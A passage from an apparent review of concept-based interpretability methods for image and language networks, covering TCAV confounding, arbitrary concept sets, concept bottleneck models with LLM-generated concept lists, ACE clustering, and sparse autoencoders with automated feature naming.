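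The researchers expected vectors for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular vessels, to point away from each other, but those made with "absent" negatives were also often the most similar pairs. The vector for regular vessels had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular vessels, and zero or less with all the others. This pattern disappeared with random negatives. The researchers suspect that the shared negative set caused it.

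A small calculation supports this. Suppose a layer has two activations, one for the presence of vessels and one for their regularity. Lesions without vessels are at (0, 0), those with regular vessels at (2, 1) and those with irregular vessels at (2, −1). The difference of averages then gives these vectors:

| Negatives | Vector for regular | Vector for irregular | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
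| Vessels absent | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 0.60 |
| Equal mix of all three kinds | (0.67, 1) | (0.67, −1) | −0.38 |
| The opposite kind | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | −1.00 |

The positive examples are the same in every row. When the negatives are images without vessels, the vectors for regular and irregular vessels both mostly represent the presence of vessels. If the network treated vessels of any kind as a sign of melanoma, "irregular vessels" would then get a high TCAV score even if irregularity made no difference. When the negatives show the opposite kind of vessel, the positives and negatives differ only in regularity.

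These problems did not show in the TCAV scores. With both negative sets, atypical and irregular concepts tended to score high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many of the scores were consistent across layers. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that neither set of medical vectors could give meaningful scores. They rejected the vectors with random negatives because the probes were too inaccurate, and those with "absent" negatives because opposite concepts were too similar.

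The second judgement may be a little severe. The calculation above suggests that a vector for "irregular vessels" can resemble its opposite and still represent somewhat irregular vessels, as opposed to no vessels. The name is wrong, though nobody could have known that from the TCAV score alone, and the vector may still be useful.

The probes for the confounders also had problems. The vector for dark borders depended mainly on the top of the picture, which suggested that most of the examples had their border there. Randomly flipping the example pictures made the probes more accurate. Even so, according to the TCAV scores, rulers counted towards melanoma in one layer and against it in a later one. The probes in the two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so there was no good reason to prefer either result.

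### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to use matched negatives, which share everything with the positives except the concept, such as empty pastures for horses or regular vessels for irregular ones. The user has to know or guess the confounder first, then find enough such pictures. An ordinary probe's false positives are an easy source of candidates. Using regular vessels as negatives also produces a relative CAV, which can show whether irregularity matters but not whether vessels do.

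Two concepts can be confounded even if they don't always occur together. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, studied this with generated sentences that they could label for tense, voice, sentiment and subject area. They varied how often two of the properties, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together in the training examples. Probes on two language models detected the properties about as well at a correlation of 0.5 as at lower correlations, but did worse at higher ones. In theory, a few examples in which only one of the two properties occurs are enough to separate them.

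This is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. Mueller and colleagues had only four properties to keep apart and 382,459 sentences for training, whereas the experiment with false positives used 50 positive pictures. They also found that even when a single sparse autoencoder feature tracked one property, steering a model with it often changed others as well.

Another remedy is to train the probe using the concept's location in each image. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used photographs with segmentation masks, which outline the object. A convolutional layer keeps a grid of positions, so at each position one can multiply the activations by the matching weights of the vector and add up the products. The researchers trained the vector to make this sum high inside the outline and low outside, rather than to sort whole pictures.

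They also tried pooling, in which each filter has the same weight at every position, so the vector can't depend on where in the picture something appears. The table gives their results, in per cent, for several ways of computing a vector. The last column is the share of the positive evidence for the concept that came from inside the outline.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy with random backgrounds | Evidence inside the outline |
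|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 82.9 | 55.1 | 16.1 |
| Ordinary probe, pooled | 84.8 | 57.1 | 18.6 |
| Difference of averages | 80.4 | 53.5 | 14.3 |
| Segmentation | 63.3 | 59.0 | 23.1 |
| Segmentation, pooled | 72.8 | 60.7 | 22.5 |
| Mixture of ordinary and segmentation, pooled | 84.8 | 58.6 | 20.5 |

Segmentation gives the best accuracy on random backgrounds, but that is still only 60.7%, and ordinary accuracy drops sharply. The masks take a lot of work, because somebody has to outline the object in every example. The method also suits only concepts that occupy a definite area, which rules out properties of the whole picture such as being in black and white. It tends to favour textures. The segmentation vector for "car" responded to shiny metal, while the ordinary one responded to wheels and roads. Pooling takes almost no extra effort and helped a little with nearly every method, so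 it is worth trying first on a convolutional network.

The difference of averages addresses a different problem. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) call it a pattern-based CAV and argue that a classifier's weights are the wrong choice of direction. A classifier uses any activation that helps it separate the two sets, including activations that are unrelated to the concept but help cancel noise.

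Suppose a concept adds 1 to activation $a_1$, and the brightness of the photograph adds the same varying amount to $a_1$ and $a_2$. The concept's true direction is (1, 0), but the best classifier uses $a_1 - a_2$, which cancels the brightness, so its CAV is (0.71, −0.71). If the class score is $a_1 + 2a_2$, its gradient is (1, 2), and the concept raises the score with a derivative of 1. The derivative along the CAV is 0.71 − 1.42 = −0.71 for every picture, so the TCAV score is 0 when it should be 1. If the pictures with and without the concept are equally bright on average, subtracting their average activations gives the right direction, (1, 0).

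Pahde and colleagues tested this by artificially adding a concept, such as a timestamp, to pictures. The resulting change in activations gave them the concept's true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and for all three collections of pictures, the pattern-based vectors were closer to this direction than a classifier's vectors were. They then used the vectors to reduce a network's reliance on timestamps as a sign of melanoma. With a timestamp on every test picture, the original network was right 28% of the time. Further training that penalised sensitivity to a classifier's vector raised this to 37% at best, while using the pattern-based vector raised it to 69%. In a second network the advantage was only two points.

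Pahde and colleagues acknowledge that pattern-based vectors are worse at detecting whether a picture shows the concept. A bigger drawback here is that they remove noise but not confounding. If the concept pictures in the example are brighter by 1 on average, the difference of averages becomes (2, 1), which is partly brightness. The table is consistent with this, since the difference of averages did worst on random backgrounds. More pictures did not help it much either. If a confounder is present in 99 of 100 positive examples, the one exception hardly affects the average, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit that exception. The difference of averages is therefore a good choice when examples are few and varied, but a poor one when they all share a background.

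A user can also inspect the vector without changing it, using a localisation map. The map splits the probe's result for one photograph into contributions from each position, which add up exactly to that result. Each contribution is the sum used in the segmentation method plus an equal share of the probe's constant. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used these maps to discover that vectors for "building" often depended on an upper corner of the picture, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. Other visualisations of the vector had not made this obvious. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) instead alters regions of retinal photographs and measures how the responses for each concept change.

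Maps don't require masks, but someone has to inspect them one photograph at a time. Like saliency maps, they also show where the evidence is without identifying it.

Similarity checks take less work. The user computes vectors for several related concepts and checks whether their cosine similarities are as expected, as Nicolson and colleagues did for regular and irregular vessels. This requires example pictures for each extra concept and a clear expectation about how the concepts are related. For example, some similarity between "sky" and "blue" doesn't indicate an error, because the sky is usually blue. Low similarity doesn't show that a vector is correct, because in a layer with thousands of activations almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. A vector for "horse" that represents pasture could therefore pass every comparison with "dog" and "car".

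A more ambitious approach analyses all the concepts together. ICON, proposed by Rane and colleagues, estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, given the other concepts and the class. Where two concepts explain the same variation, ICON attributes it to the one more strongly connected to the activations. It reports the remaining variation as unexplained, which may indicate that an important concept is missing. In simulations, raising the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts from 0 to 0.6 made a linear probe assign the irrelevant ones 8 to 12 times as much importance. With ICON, their importance rose by at most a fifth.

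Rane and colleagues also applied ICON to a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy. Linear probes gave high scores to sex, binge drinking and several health measures, but ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex. When the researchers retrained the network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to chance, which supports ICON's attribution.

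ICON needs a few hundred examples labeled for every concept, whereas a CAV needs one set of pictures for one concept. Its rule for shared variation is also a convention. If horses and pastures nearly always occur together, the data can't show which of them the network represents, but ICON will still attribute the shared variation to one of them. Like a probe, ICON only observes the activations, so Rane and colleagues advise following it with a separate test, such as the retraining on balanced data.

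### Why the user may not notice

All of these remedies depend on somebody suspecting that the vector is wrong. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues argue that people who train a probe for a concept of their own are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes. Researchers have to study a discovered pattern before they can name it, but a user-defined concept has a name before its vector exists, and the user may never ask whether the name fits. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues base this argument on how the field treats the two kinds of vector, not on an experiment with users, but there are good reasons to believe it.

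One reason is that users scrutinize unexpected results more closely. A user who expects stripes to matter and gets a low score will suspect the examples, collect better ones and try again, but after a high score there seems to be nothing to fix. Suppose a meaningless vector passes the significance test 5% of the time and the user tries up to five sets of pictures. The chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. Pfau and colleagues found false-positive rates far higher than 5% for TCAV's own test.

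Confounded vectors can also give the expected answer. In the melanoma case, any dermatologist would have expected high scores for irregular streaks and vessels, and a user who stopped there would have reported that the network reasons like a doctor. Similarly, grass may well raise the zebra score. A "stripes" vector that actually represents grass would then seem to confirm that stripes matter, and the user would have no reason to look further.

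Users often check a vector by looking at the pictures that best match it, which can make this worse. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did this for "car", they ranked only photographs that contained cars, so every picture at the top showed a car whatever the vector represented. They could still see that the ordinary vector favoured wide street scenes, but they were looking for confounders. Someone looking only for cars would have seen one in every picture and might have missed the confounder.

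A better check is to use the vector to rank pictures that lack the concept, then show the top ones to a person who doesn't know the concept's name. If that person says the pictures show roads, the user has learned that the vector partly represents roads and that pictures of roads without the concept should be added as negatives.

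## Arbitrary concept sets

A user can follow all this advice, get a vector that represents only stripes, and still give a one-sided account of the zebra classifier. Suppose its zebra score is 3 × colouring + 2 × stripes + 1 × mane, and the three properties occur independently in the user's pictures. A user who tests stripes and manes will find that the network relies mainly on stripes, while one who tests colouring and stripes will find that it relies mainly on colouring. Their explanations differ because they tested different concepts, even though neither user made a mistake and none of the concepts is confounded.

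A concept set is arbitrary if an equally defensible choice would have given a different explanation. Besides the list of concepts, the user chooses the pictures that define each concept, the counterexamples, the layer and how many concepts to try.

### One network, two probe datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how much an explanation depends on the probe dataset. They explained the same scene classifier twice, once with ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and once with Pascal (10,103 pictures). Both datasets come from the Broden collection and have labels for objects and their parts.

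The simplest of their methods fits a weighted sum of the concept labels to the network's predictions for each scene, with a penalty that favours short lists. The concepts with the largest weights included:

| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
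| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

The hockey arena is the most striking case, but the bedroom is a better example of an arbitrary choice, and a more worrying one. Pascal probably contains few pictures of ice rinks, and anyone who noticed this would prefer ADE20k for the arena. For the bedroom, both lists look reasonable, and a user who had seen only one would have no reason to doubt it.

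Ramaswamy and colleagues also used network dissection to name each neuron after the concept it matches best. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different names from the two datasets. One was named after pool tables using ADE20k and after horses using Pascal. A neuron can respond to several things, so both names might be right, but the match with the other dataset's concept was usually below the method's cut-off of 0.04, on a scale where 1 is a perfect overlap. Some names were poor to begin with. The pool-table neuron's match with pool tables was only 0.069.

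The third method was TCAV. For each of 32 concepts that were common enough in both datasets, the researchers trained one CAV on each dataset. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average area under the curve of 92% for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. But the average cosine similarity between a concept's two vectors was close to zero (the paper gives 0.078 in the text and 0.087 in a table). For "rock" it was −0.024. Two random directions in a layer with 512 activations have a similarity between −0.09 and 0.09 about 95% of the time.

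The researchers suspect the cause is the datasets' different make-up. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. This is probably part of the answer, but two vectors can also point in different directions and detect a concept equally well, because many combinations of activations may reveal it. Training two vectors on separate halves of ADE20k would show how similar to expect them to be when the dataset stays the same.

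The pictures of the class under study seem to matter less than the probe dataset. In *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*, Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues trained 48 networks to recognise melanoma, using three collections of skin photographs that differed in features such as brightness and contrast. They computed the CAVs for eight medical signs from a fourth collection, then calculated the TCAV scores on each of the first three. After they combined the scores for groups of concepts, the typical score changed by only 0.022 on average from one collection to another, although for one network the difference reached 0.238.

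This is good news for a hospital that wants to use a network tested elsewhere. It doesn't contradict the results for ADE20k and Pascal, since the probe dataset never changed. Combining the scores may also have hidden some changes, because a rise for one concept can cancel a fall for another.

### How many concepts people can use

Some methods use all of the almost 1,200 concepts labeled in Broden instead of selecting among them, but the resulting explanations can be hard to read. In one example from Ramaswamy and colleagues, the explanation for a single prediction of "bedroom" was a weighted sum of 37 concepts.

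They tested how well 125 online participants coped with such explanations. Some participants saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. For each of ten photographs, they marked which concepts were present, and the software used their marks to calculate a score for each of four possible scenes. The others saw ten example pictures for each scene instead of concepts, and guessed the network's answer from those.

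| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Network's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept explanations, the last column shows how often the scene with the highest score was the network's answer. Longer lists took more time and made people miss more concepts, but they hardly affected this rate. Concepts also had little advantage over plain examples, given standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points.

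The participants then chose between explanations of different lengths, after seeing how many of the network's predictions each would explain correctly. 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation should have no more than 32 concepts. This limit is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it reflects what people preferred more than what they could do. Recognition was already worse with 16 concepts than with 8, and nobody had to work with 64. The researchers note that engineers looking for faults in a network might accept a longer list than these participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning.

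Any such limit makes the choice of concepts more important. A user with 1,197 labelled concepts and room for 32 has to leave out 97% of them.

### The layer and the random pictures

TCAV scores describe a single layer, and several layers may be equally good candidates. Nicolson and colleagues call two concept vectors consistent if adding one in an earlier layer has the same effect as adding the other in a later layer. If $f$ is the computation that turns the earlier activations $a_1$ into the later ones $a_2$, this means that

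$$f(a_1 + v_1) = a_2 + v_2$$

for every input. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, shows why this usually fails. Suppose that each layer has one neuron and $v_1$ is 1. If $a_1$ is 2, adding $v_1$ raises the later activation from 2 to 3, so $v_2$ would have to be 1. If $a_1$ is −3, the later activation stays at 0, so $v_2$ would have to be 0. No single $v_2$ works for both inputs.

Nicolson and colleagues checked this on ResNet50 with CAVs for stripes from an earlier and a later layer. Even when they adjusted the later vector to match the earlier one as closely as possible, the two had different effects. Ordinary CAVs were less consistent across layers than the adjusted pair but more consistent than random vectors, so the layers had something in common.

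TCAV scores can therefore conflict between layers. In a network trained on the artificial pictures of coloured shapes, crosses counted towards the class "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in the next. In ResNet50, stripes raised the scores for tigers and leopards in a late layer, but earlier layers were not sensitive to stripes. Probe accuracy was above 93% in every layer for the shapes and above 96% for the stripes, so it gave no reason to prefer one layer over another.

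To find out how common such disagreements are, the researchers calculated

$$S_{\text{consistent}} = |2(p - 0.5)|$$

where $p$ is the share of layers in which the concept's TCAV score is higher than the average score of random vectors. If all of four layers agree, the result is 1. If three agree it is 0.5, and if they split evenly it is 0. The average was 0.84 for the artificial pictures and 0.87 for ResNet50, so the layers agreed in most cases. But for 23% of the combinations of concept and class in the artificial pictures, and 14% of those in ResNet50, the result was 0.5 or lower. A user who tests one layer has a fair chance of getting an answer that another layer would contradict.

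Nicolson and colleagues suspect that each layer represents a different aspect of the concept. If so, conflicting scores from different layers can all be correct, and a user who reports only one of them leaves out part of the answer. Averaging the scores would not help much, because a high score for crosses in one layer and a low score in the next might average 0.5, which describes neither layer.

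The choice of random pictures is less of a problem. For a layer of ResNet50 and the concepts "striped", "dotted" and "zigzagged", Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score was roughly

$$\frac{0.0396}{N} + 0.00134$$

where $N$ is the number of random pictures. With 10 pictures, the standard deviation is therefore about 0.07, and with 290 it is about 0.04. It hardly falls any further after that, but a user who averages ten runs with 290 pictures each can reduce it to about 0.01. In one implementation, doubling the number of runs took about 1.5 times as long.

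A user who needs a stable vector, for example to steer a model, should instead put more pictures into each run. In either case, repetition works because all the random pictures come from one collection, so the average converges to a fixed value. That value depends on the collection, so random photographs of streets would give a different vector for the same concept than random photographs of skin, however many runs the user averages.

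### How many concepts the user tries

Testing many concepts and reporting the ones that pass also produces an arbitrary set. Suppose a user tests 20 concepts that have no effect on the zebra score, and each has a 5% chance of passing the significance test by accident. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The user can then report that polka dots, for example, matter to the recognition of zebras, and the finding looks the same as if polka dots had been the only concept tested. If the user tested all 1,197 of Broden's concepts, they could expect about 60 findings by chance, almost twice as many as needed for an explanation of 32 concepts.

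TCAV tests for the same class are usually not independent. They share photographs and gradients, and often random pictures, so an accident that affects the result for one concept may affect others too. The chance of at least one false finding could therefore be well below 64%. The expected number of false findings is still 20 × 0.05, or one, because it doesn't depend on how the tests are related. When the tests are closely related, fewer sets of 20 contain a false finding, but those that do tend to contain more of them.

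The Bonferroni correction works whether or not the tests are independent. With 20 concepts, the threshold becomes 0.0025, and the chance of any false finding falls to at most 5%. Dividing by only 2, as Kim and colleagues did, would leave a 40% chance of a false finding across 20 independent tests. The divisor also has to count every layer and class the user tests, so 20 concepts in five layers make 100 tests.

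A stricter threshold makes a test more likely to miss a concept with a weak effect. It also can't fix a test that gives false positives more often than its threshold implies, as TCAV's t-test did for Pfau and colleagues. The 64% may therefore be far too low for a user who relies on that test.

### Complete sets are not unique

The user who tested only stripes and manes missed colouring, the most important property in the example. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way to detect such gaps. They measure the completeness of a set of concepts, meaning how far the concept scores alone are sufficient to explain the network's predictions. A concept score here is a measure of how strongly one input shows the concept. In terms of accuracy, one can write completeness as

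$$\eta = \frac{A_C - A_0}{A_f - A_0}$$

where $A_f$ is the network's accuracy, $A_C$ is the best accuracy that anyone can achieve from the concept scores alone, and $A_0$ is the accuracy of guessing. If the network is right 80% of the time, the concept scores allow 66% and guessing gives 10%, completeness is 56/70, or 0.8.

Low completeness shows that a set of concepts lacks something important, but a set can have high completeness without meaning anything. In a layer with 512 activations, the scores along any 512 independent directions are enough to reconstruct the activations exactly, so even 512 random directions would have a completeness of 1. Yeh and colleagues therefore also look for concepts that people can interpret.

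But several sets of concepts may be both complete and interpretable. Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022) demonstrate this with an artificial task in *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*. The task has 1,200 points on a flat surface, in six clusters that form a hexagon, and each point belongs to one of two classes. A straight line can divide the clusters in 15 ways, and each division is a candidate concept, defined by which side of the line a point is on. It takes at least three of these concepts to classify the points correctly, and seven combinations do so. All seven are complete, so completeness gives no reason to choose one over another.

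The researchers wanted a method to offer an expert several such combinations. They generated many small models that solve the task, discarded the inaccurate ones and picked 20 that differed as much as possible. The best versions of the method found six of the seven combinations, but others found only one, depending on how each version measured and selected for difference. When the researchers fixed one concept in advance, as an expert might, there were two ways to complete the set, and every version found both.

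In a second task, based on hospital records, the label depended on whether at least two of five vital signs had passed a danger threshold. Only one concept set was correct, and the method recovered four of its five concepts but missed blood pressure. So a method can also return a plausible but incomplete set.

The seven combinations describe the task, and a network trained on it might use only one of them. The other six could still be complete, because completeness only requires predicting the right answers. Finding out which combination the network uses would require an intervention on its activations, as with an accurate probe.

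### Lists written by a language model

Letting a language model write the list of concepts might be better than having people choose them arbitrarily. Researchers have tried this mainly with concept bottleneck models, which have the explanation built in. They first estimate how strongly each concept on a list is present, then predict the class from those estimates alone. Early versions needed training pictures labeled for every concept. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) obtained its concepts from GPT-3 instead, which made it practical to train these models on large datasets.

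When a language model supplies the concepts, the wording of the request affects the list. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) asks GPT-4 for the most important features for recognising a class, and separately for the things most commonly seen around it. The second request might add grass to the list for zebras. Without that request, grass might be missing from the explanation even if the network had learned to rely on it.

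The lists then pass through filters. The same paper removes concepts longer than 30 characters, while *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) allows 50. "Black and white vertical stripes" has 32 characters, so it would pass only the second limit. The 2025 paper also removes any concept whose similarity to a class label or another concept is above 0.9, and any whose similarity to every training picture is below 0.2. These rules are sensible, but nothing about the network being explained requires these particular numbers.

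Accuracy doesn't show which list of concepts is best. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) compared concepts from GPT-3 with concepts that people had written for WordNet and Wikipedia. GPT-3's concepts gave higher accuracy when there was only one training picture per class. With more pictures, their accuracy was lower by less than one percentage point on average. Human judges preferred GPT-3's concepts for ImageNet, which is a reason to use them, but it doesn't show that they describe the network better.

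*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* describes its method as quite robust to small changes in the concept list. That is good for a classifier, but it also means that a missing concept may not noticeably lower performance. The paper acknowledges that GPT-3's answers vary between requests and sometimes omit important concepts, and it suggests working with a human expert.

For film reviews, *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) started with concepts supplied by people (acting, storyline, emotional arousal and cinematography) and used ChatGPT to add more in the same style. The additions may be good, but they depend on the starting examples, and ChatGPT might have added different concepts to a list that began with "price" and "length".

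Using a language model to list the concepts moves the arbitrary choices into the prompt, the filters and the randomness of the model's answers. Anyone can read a prompt, change it and run it again, which is harder to do with an expert's intuition. But the list still reflects what people have written about zebras, whereas the user wants to know how one network recognises them.

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, start from the network instead. They train a sparse autoencoder on its activations to get a large pool of unnamed patterns (8,192 in the image experiments). They also train an ordinary classifier on the same activations as a "teacher". A second, simpler classifier may use only the patterns selected so far. In each round, the method finds the pictures on which the two classifiers differ most and adds the pattern that best accounts for the difference. An automated agent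 names the selected patterns only after the selection is finished.

For ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, the method selected 34 patterns on average and was slightly more accurate than the teacher. For seven types of skin lesion, it needed 447 patterns and was 2.2 percentage points less accurate. It needed 135 patterns just to reach 90% of its final accuracy on the lesions, far more than the 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend. A user may therefore have to choose between a nearly complete list and one short enough for people to read.

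Stammer and colleagues also tried selecting patterns at random, with these results:

| Task | Selected patterns | Accuracy compared with teacher | Random patterns | Accuracy compared with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 easy classes | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
| 102 kinds of flower | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| 7 types of skin lesion | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |

On the first two tasks, random concept sets were almost as accurate as selected ones, though they were larger and their patterns were less coherent. Selection clearly helps, especially for the lesions, but accurate predictions alone don't show that a set is the right one.

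This method removes some of the arbitrariness because no language model writes the list and every addition depends on what the teacher does. The pool is still somewhat arbitrary, since it depends on the autoencoder's size and the pictures used to train it. The method cannot select a concept that is missing from the pool, even if the teacher relies on it. If the teacher relies on a misleading shortcut, the selected patterns will tend to reproduce it, which is desirable in an explanation of the network but not in a replacement for it.

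### Making the choice matter less

One remedy is to write down the concepts, the pictures, the layers and the significance threshold before computing any scores, as medical researchers do when they register a clinical trial. This fixes the number of tests, so the correction for multiple testing can be accurate. It also prevents a user from changing the pictures until the expected concept passes. Registration takes almost no effort, but the list of concepts is still just as arbitrary, because another user could have registered a different one.

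Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. This would have ruled out explaining hockey arenas with pictures that show no ice rinks. They admit this is hard, because few large datasets have concept labels. The advice can also conflict with the remedies for confounding. If nearly all the zebras in the training data stand on grass, so will those in a matching probe dataset. The user then needs unusual pictures, such as zebras on concrete, to separate stripes from grass. A sensible compromise is to match the general kind of picture but vary what appears alongside the concept.

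The remaining option is to repeat the test with several defensible choices and report all the results. Suppose a user has two suitable probe datasets and three suitable layers, and gets these TCAV scores for zebras:

| Concept | Dataset A, three layers | Dataset B, three layers | Scores above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.91, 0.88, 0.95 | 0.84, 0.79, 0.90 | 6 of 6 |
| Grass | 0.85, 0.62, 0.30 | 0.55, 0.41, 0.72 | 4 of 6 |

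A user who ran only the first test would report 0.91 for stripes and 0.85 for grass, and might conclude that both matter. All six scores support that conclusion about stripes, but the result for grass depends on the dataset and the layer. Running the other tests adds only modest work, since each layer needs just one set of gradients.

The same approach works for whole lists of concepts. Brown and colleagues propose showing an expert several sets that predict equally well and letting the expert choose the one that best fits their expectations. This is reasonable for building a model that the expert will have to use, but for explaining an existing network it invites confirmation bias, because a dermatologist would naturally pick the set that matches how dermatologists reason. It would be safer to report all the sets and mark the concepts that appear in most of them.

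Agreement between settings is stronger evidence when the settings differ a lot. If stripes score highly with two collections of wildlife photographs, both vectors may depend on grass in the photographs. Grass is a much less likely explanation if stripes also score highly with a collection of striped fabrics.

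## Concepts discovered from the model

A user can avoid choosing concepts in advance by searching a layer's activations for recurring patterns and naming them afterwards.

### Clusters of image segments

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that collects TCAV's concept pictures automatically instead of relying on the user. ACE takes about 50 photographs of one class, such as police vans, and cuts each into segments at three resolutions (15, 50 and 80 segments per photograph), so that some segments show a whole object and others only a texture. It enlarges each segment to the size of a full picture, runs it through the network and records one layer's activations. It then groups segments with similar activations into clusters and discards segments far from their cluster's centre. Each cluster becomes a set of concept pictures,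 for which ACE computes a TCAV score.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes. For police vans, the lettering on the side was important and the asphalt underneath was not. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball, probably because jerseys were so common in the training photographs. The researchers found one in 48 of the 50 they checked. A user who tested only "ball" and "hoop" would have missed the importance of the jerseys.

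The clusters made sense to people. Thirty participants tried to find the odd one out among six images, and were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. They agreed less about names. When they described a cluster in one word, 56% on average used the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 participants wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". Those names would lead to different follow-up tests, one using pictures of people and the other using pictures of faces.

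ACE can only find concepts that fill a segment, so it can find stripes and jerseys but not the lighting of a whole scene. It also puts each segment in a single cluster, although a patch of zebra is at once striped, furry, and black and white.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this restriction by describing each list of activations as a sum of several features. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, explain its usual form. An encoder turns the layer's $D$ activations, $x$, into $M$ feature values, $z$, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activations from those values:

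$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ holds one feature's weights. The encoder multiplies the activations by these weights, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in the activations. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's value and adds up the results. The $b$ terms are constants that training adjusts along with the weights.

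$M$ is usually much larger than $D$, because a network may represent more concepts than it has neurons. This would also explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. But with so many features, an SAE could rebuild the activations in countless ways that mean nothing to anyone, just as 512 random directions can have a completeness of 1. The loss therefore also rewards sparsity:

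$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term of the training loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature values multiplied by a constant, $\lambda$. Training needs a large collection of activations but no labels.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activations (3, 4) in two ways without error, either as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.7 for the first description and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single feature. If many inputs have activations along (0.6, 0.8), a feature with that direction lowers the loss for all of them. The same direction was the CAV for stripes in the earlier example, but here nobody had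 to supply striped pictures to find it.

The penalty also makes the SAE slightly underestimate the values of the features it uses. In the example, the loss is lowest at a value of 4.95, not 5. A popular alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest feature values for each input, setting the rest to zero.

Sparsity is reasonable to require, since the internet covers a huge number of concepts but one sentence contains only a few. However, it does not guarantee that a feature means anything to a person. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained an SAE on CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. In their user study, the images that activated an SAE feature had more in common than those that activated a CLIP neuron, but some SAE features still had no consistent theme.

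### Where the names come from

An SAE with 100,000 features has too many for people to name by hand, so researchers usually have a language model name them. They show it some texts that strongly activate a feature and some that do not, and ask what the first group has in common. To check the name, they have a language model judge which of a new set of texts contain the named concept. The name gets a high score if the texts it picks match the ones that activate the feature.

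Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, scored names this way, using 100 texts that activated each feature and 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the names scored below 0.62. Guessing should give about 0.5, so a typical name captures part of what activates a feature but leaves a lot out.

Some names are wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that identified Italian places almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.989, but had been automatically named "names of researchers and scientific authors". Other names are too broad. A feature called "mentions of living rooms" detected that phrase in English sentences with an area under the curve of 0.99, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. The feature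 did not respond to the French phrase at all. A naming model given only English texts has no evidence of this limit.

Rao and colleagues show how much a feature's name depends on the available words. CLIP represents words and pictures in the same space, so they could name each feature by finding the word closest to its direction in a list of 20,000 common English words. Two features were named "bridge". When the researchers removed that word from the list, the names changed to "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known arch bridge and suspension bridge respectively. When they instead added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, the features got those names. The SAE was the same in every case, but a user who read "prague" might conclude that CLIP had learned to recognise a city.

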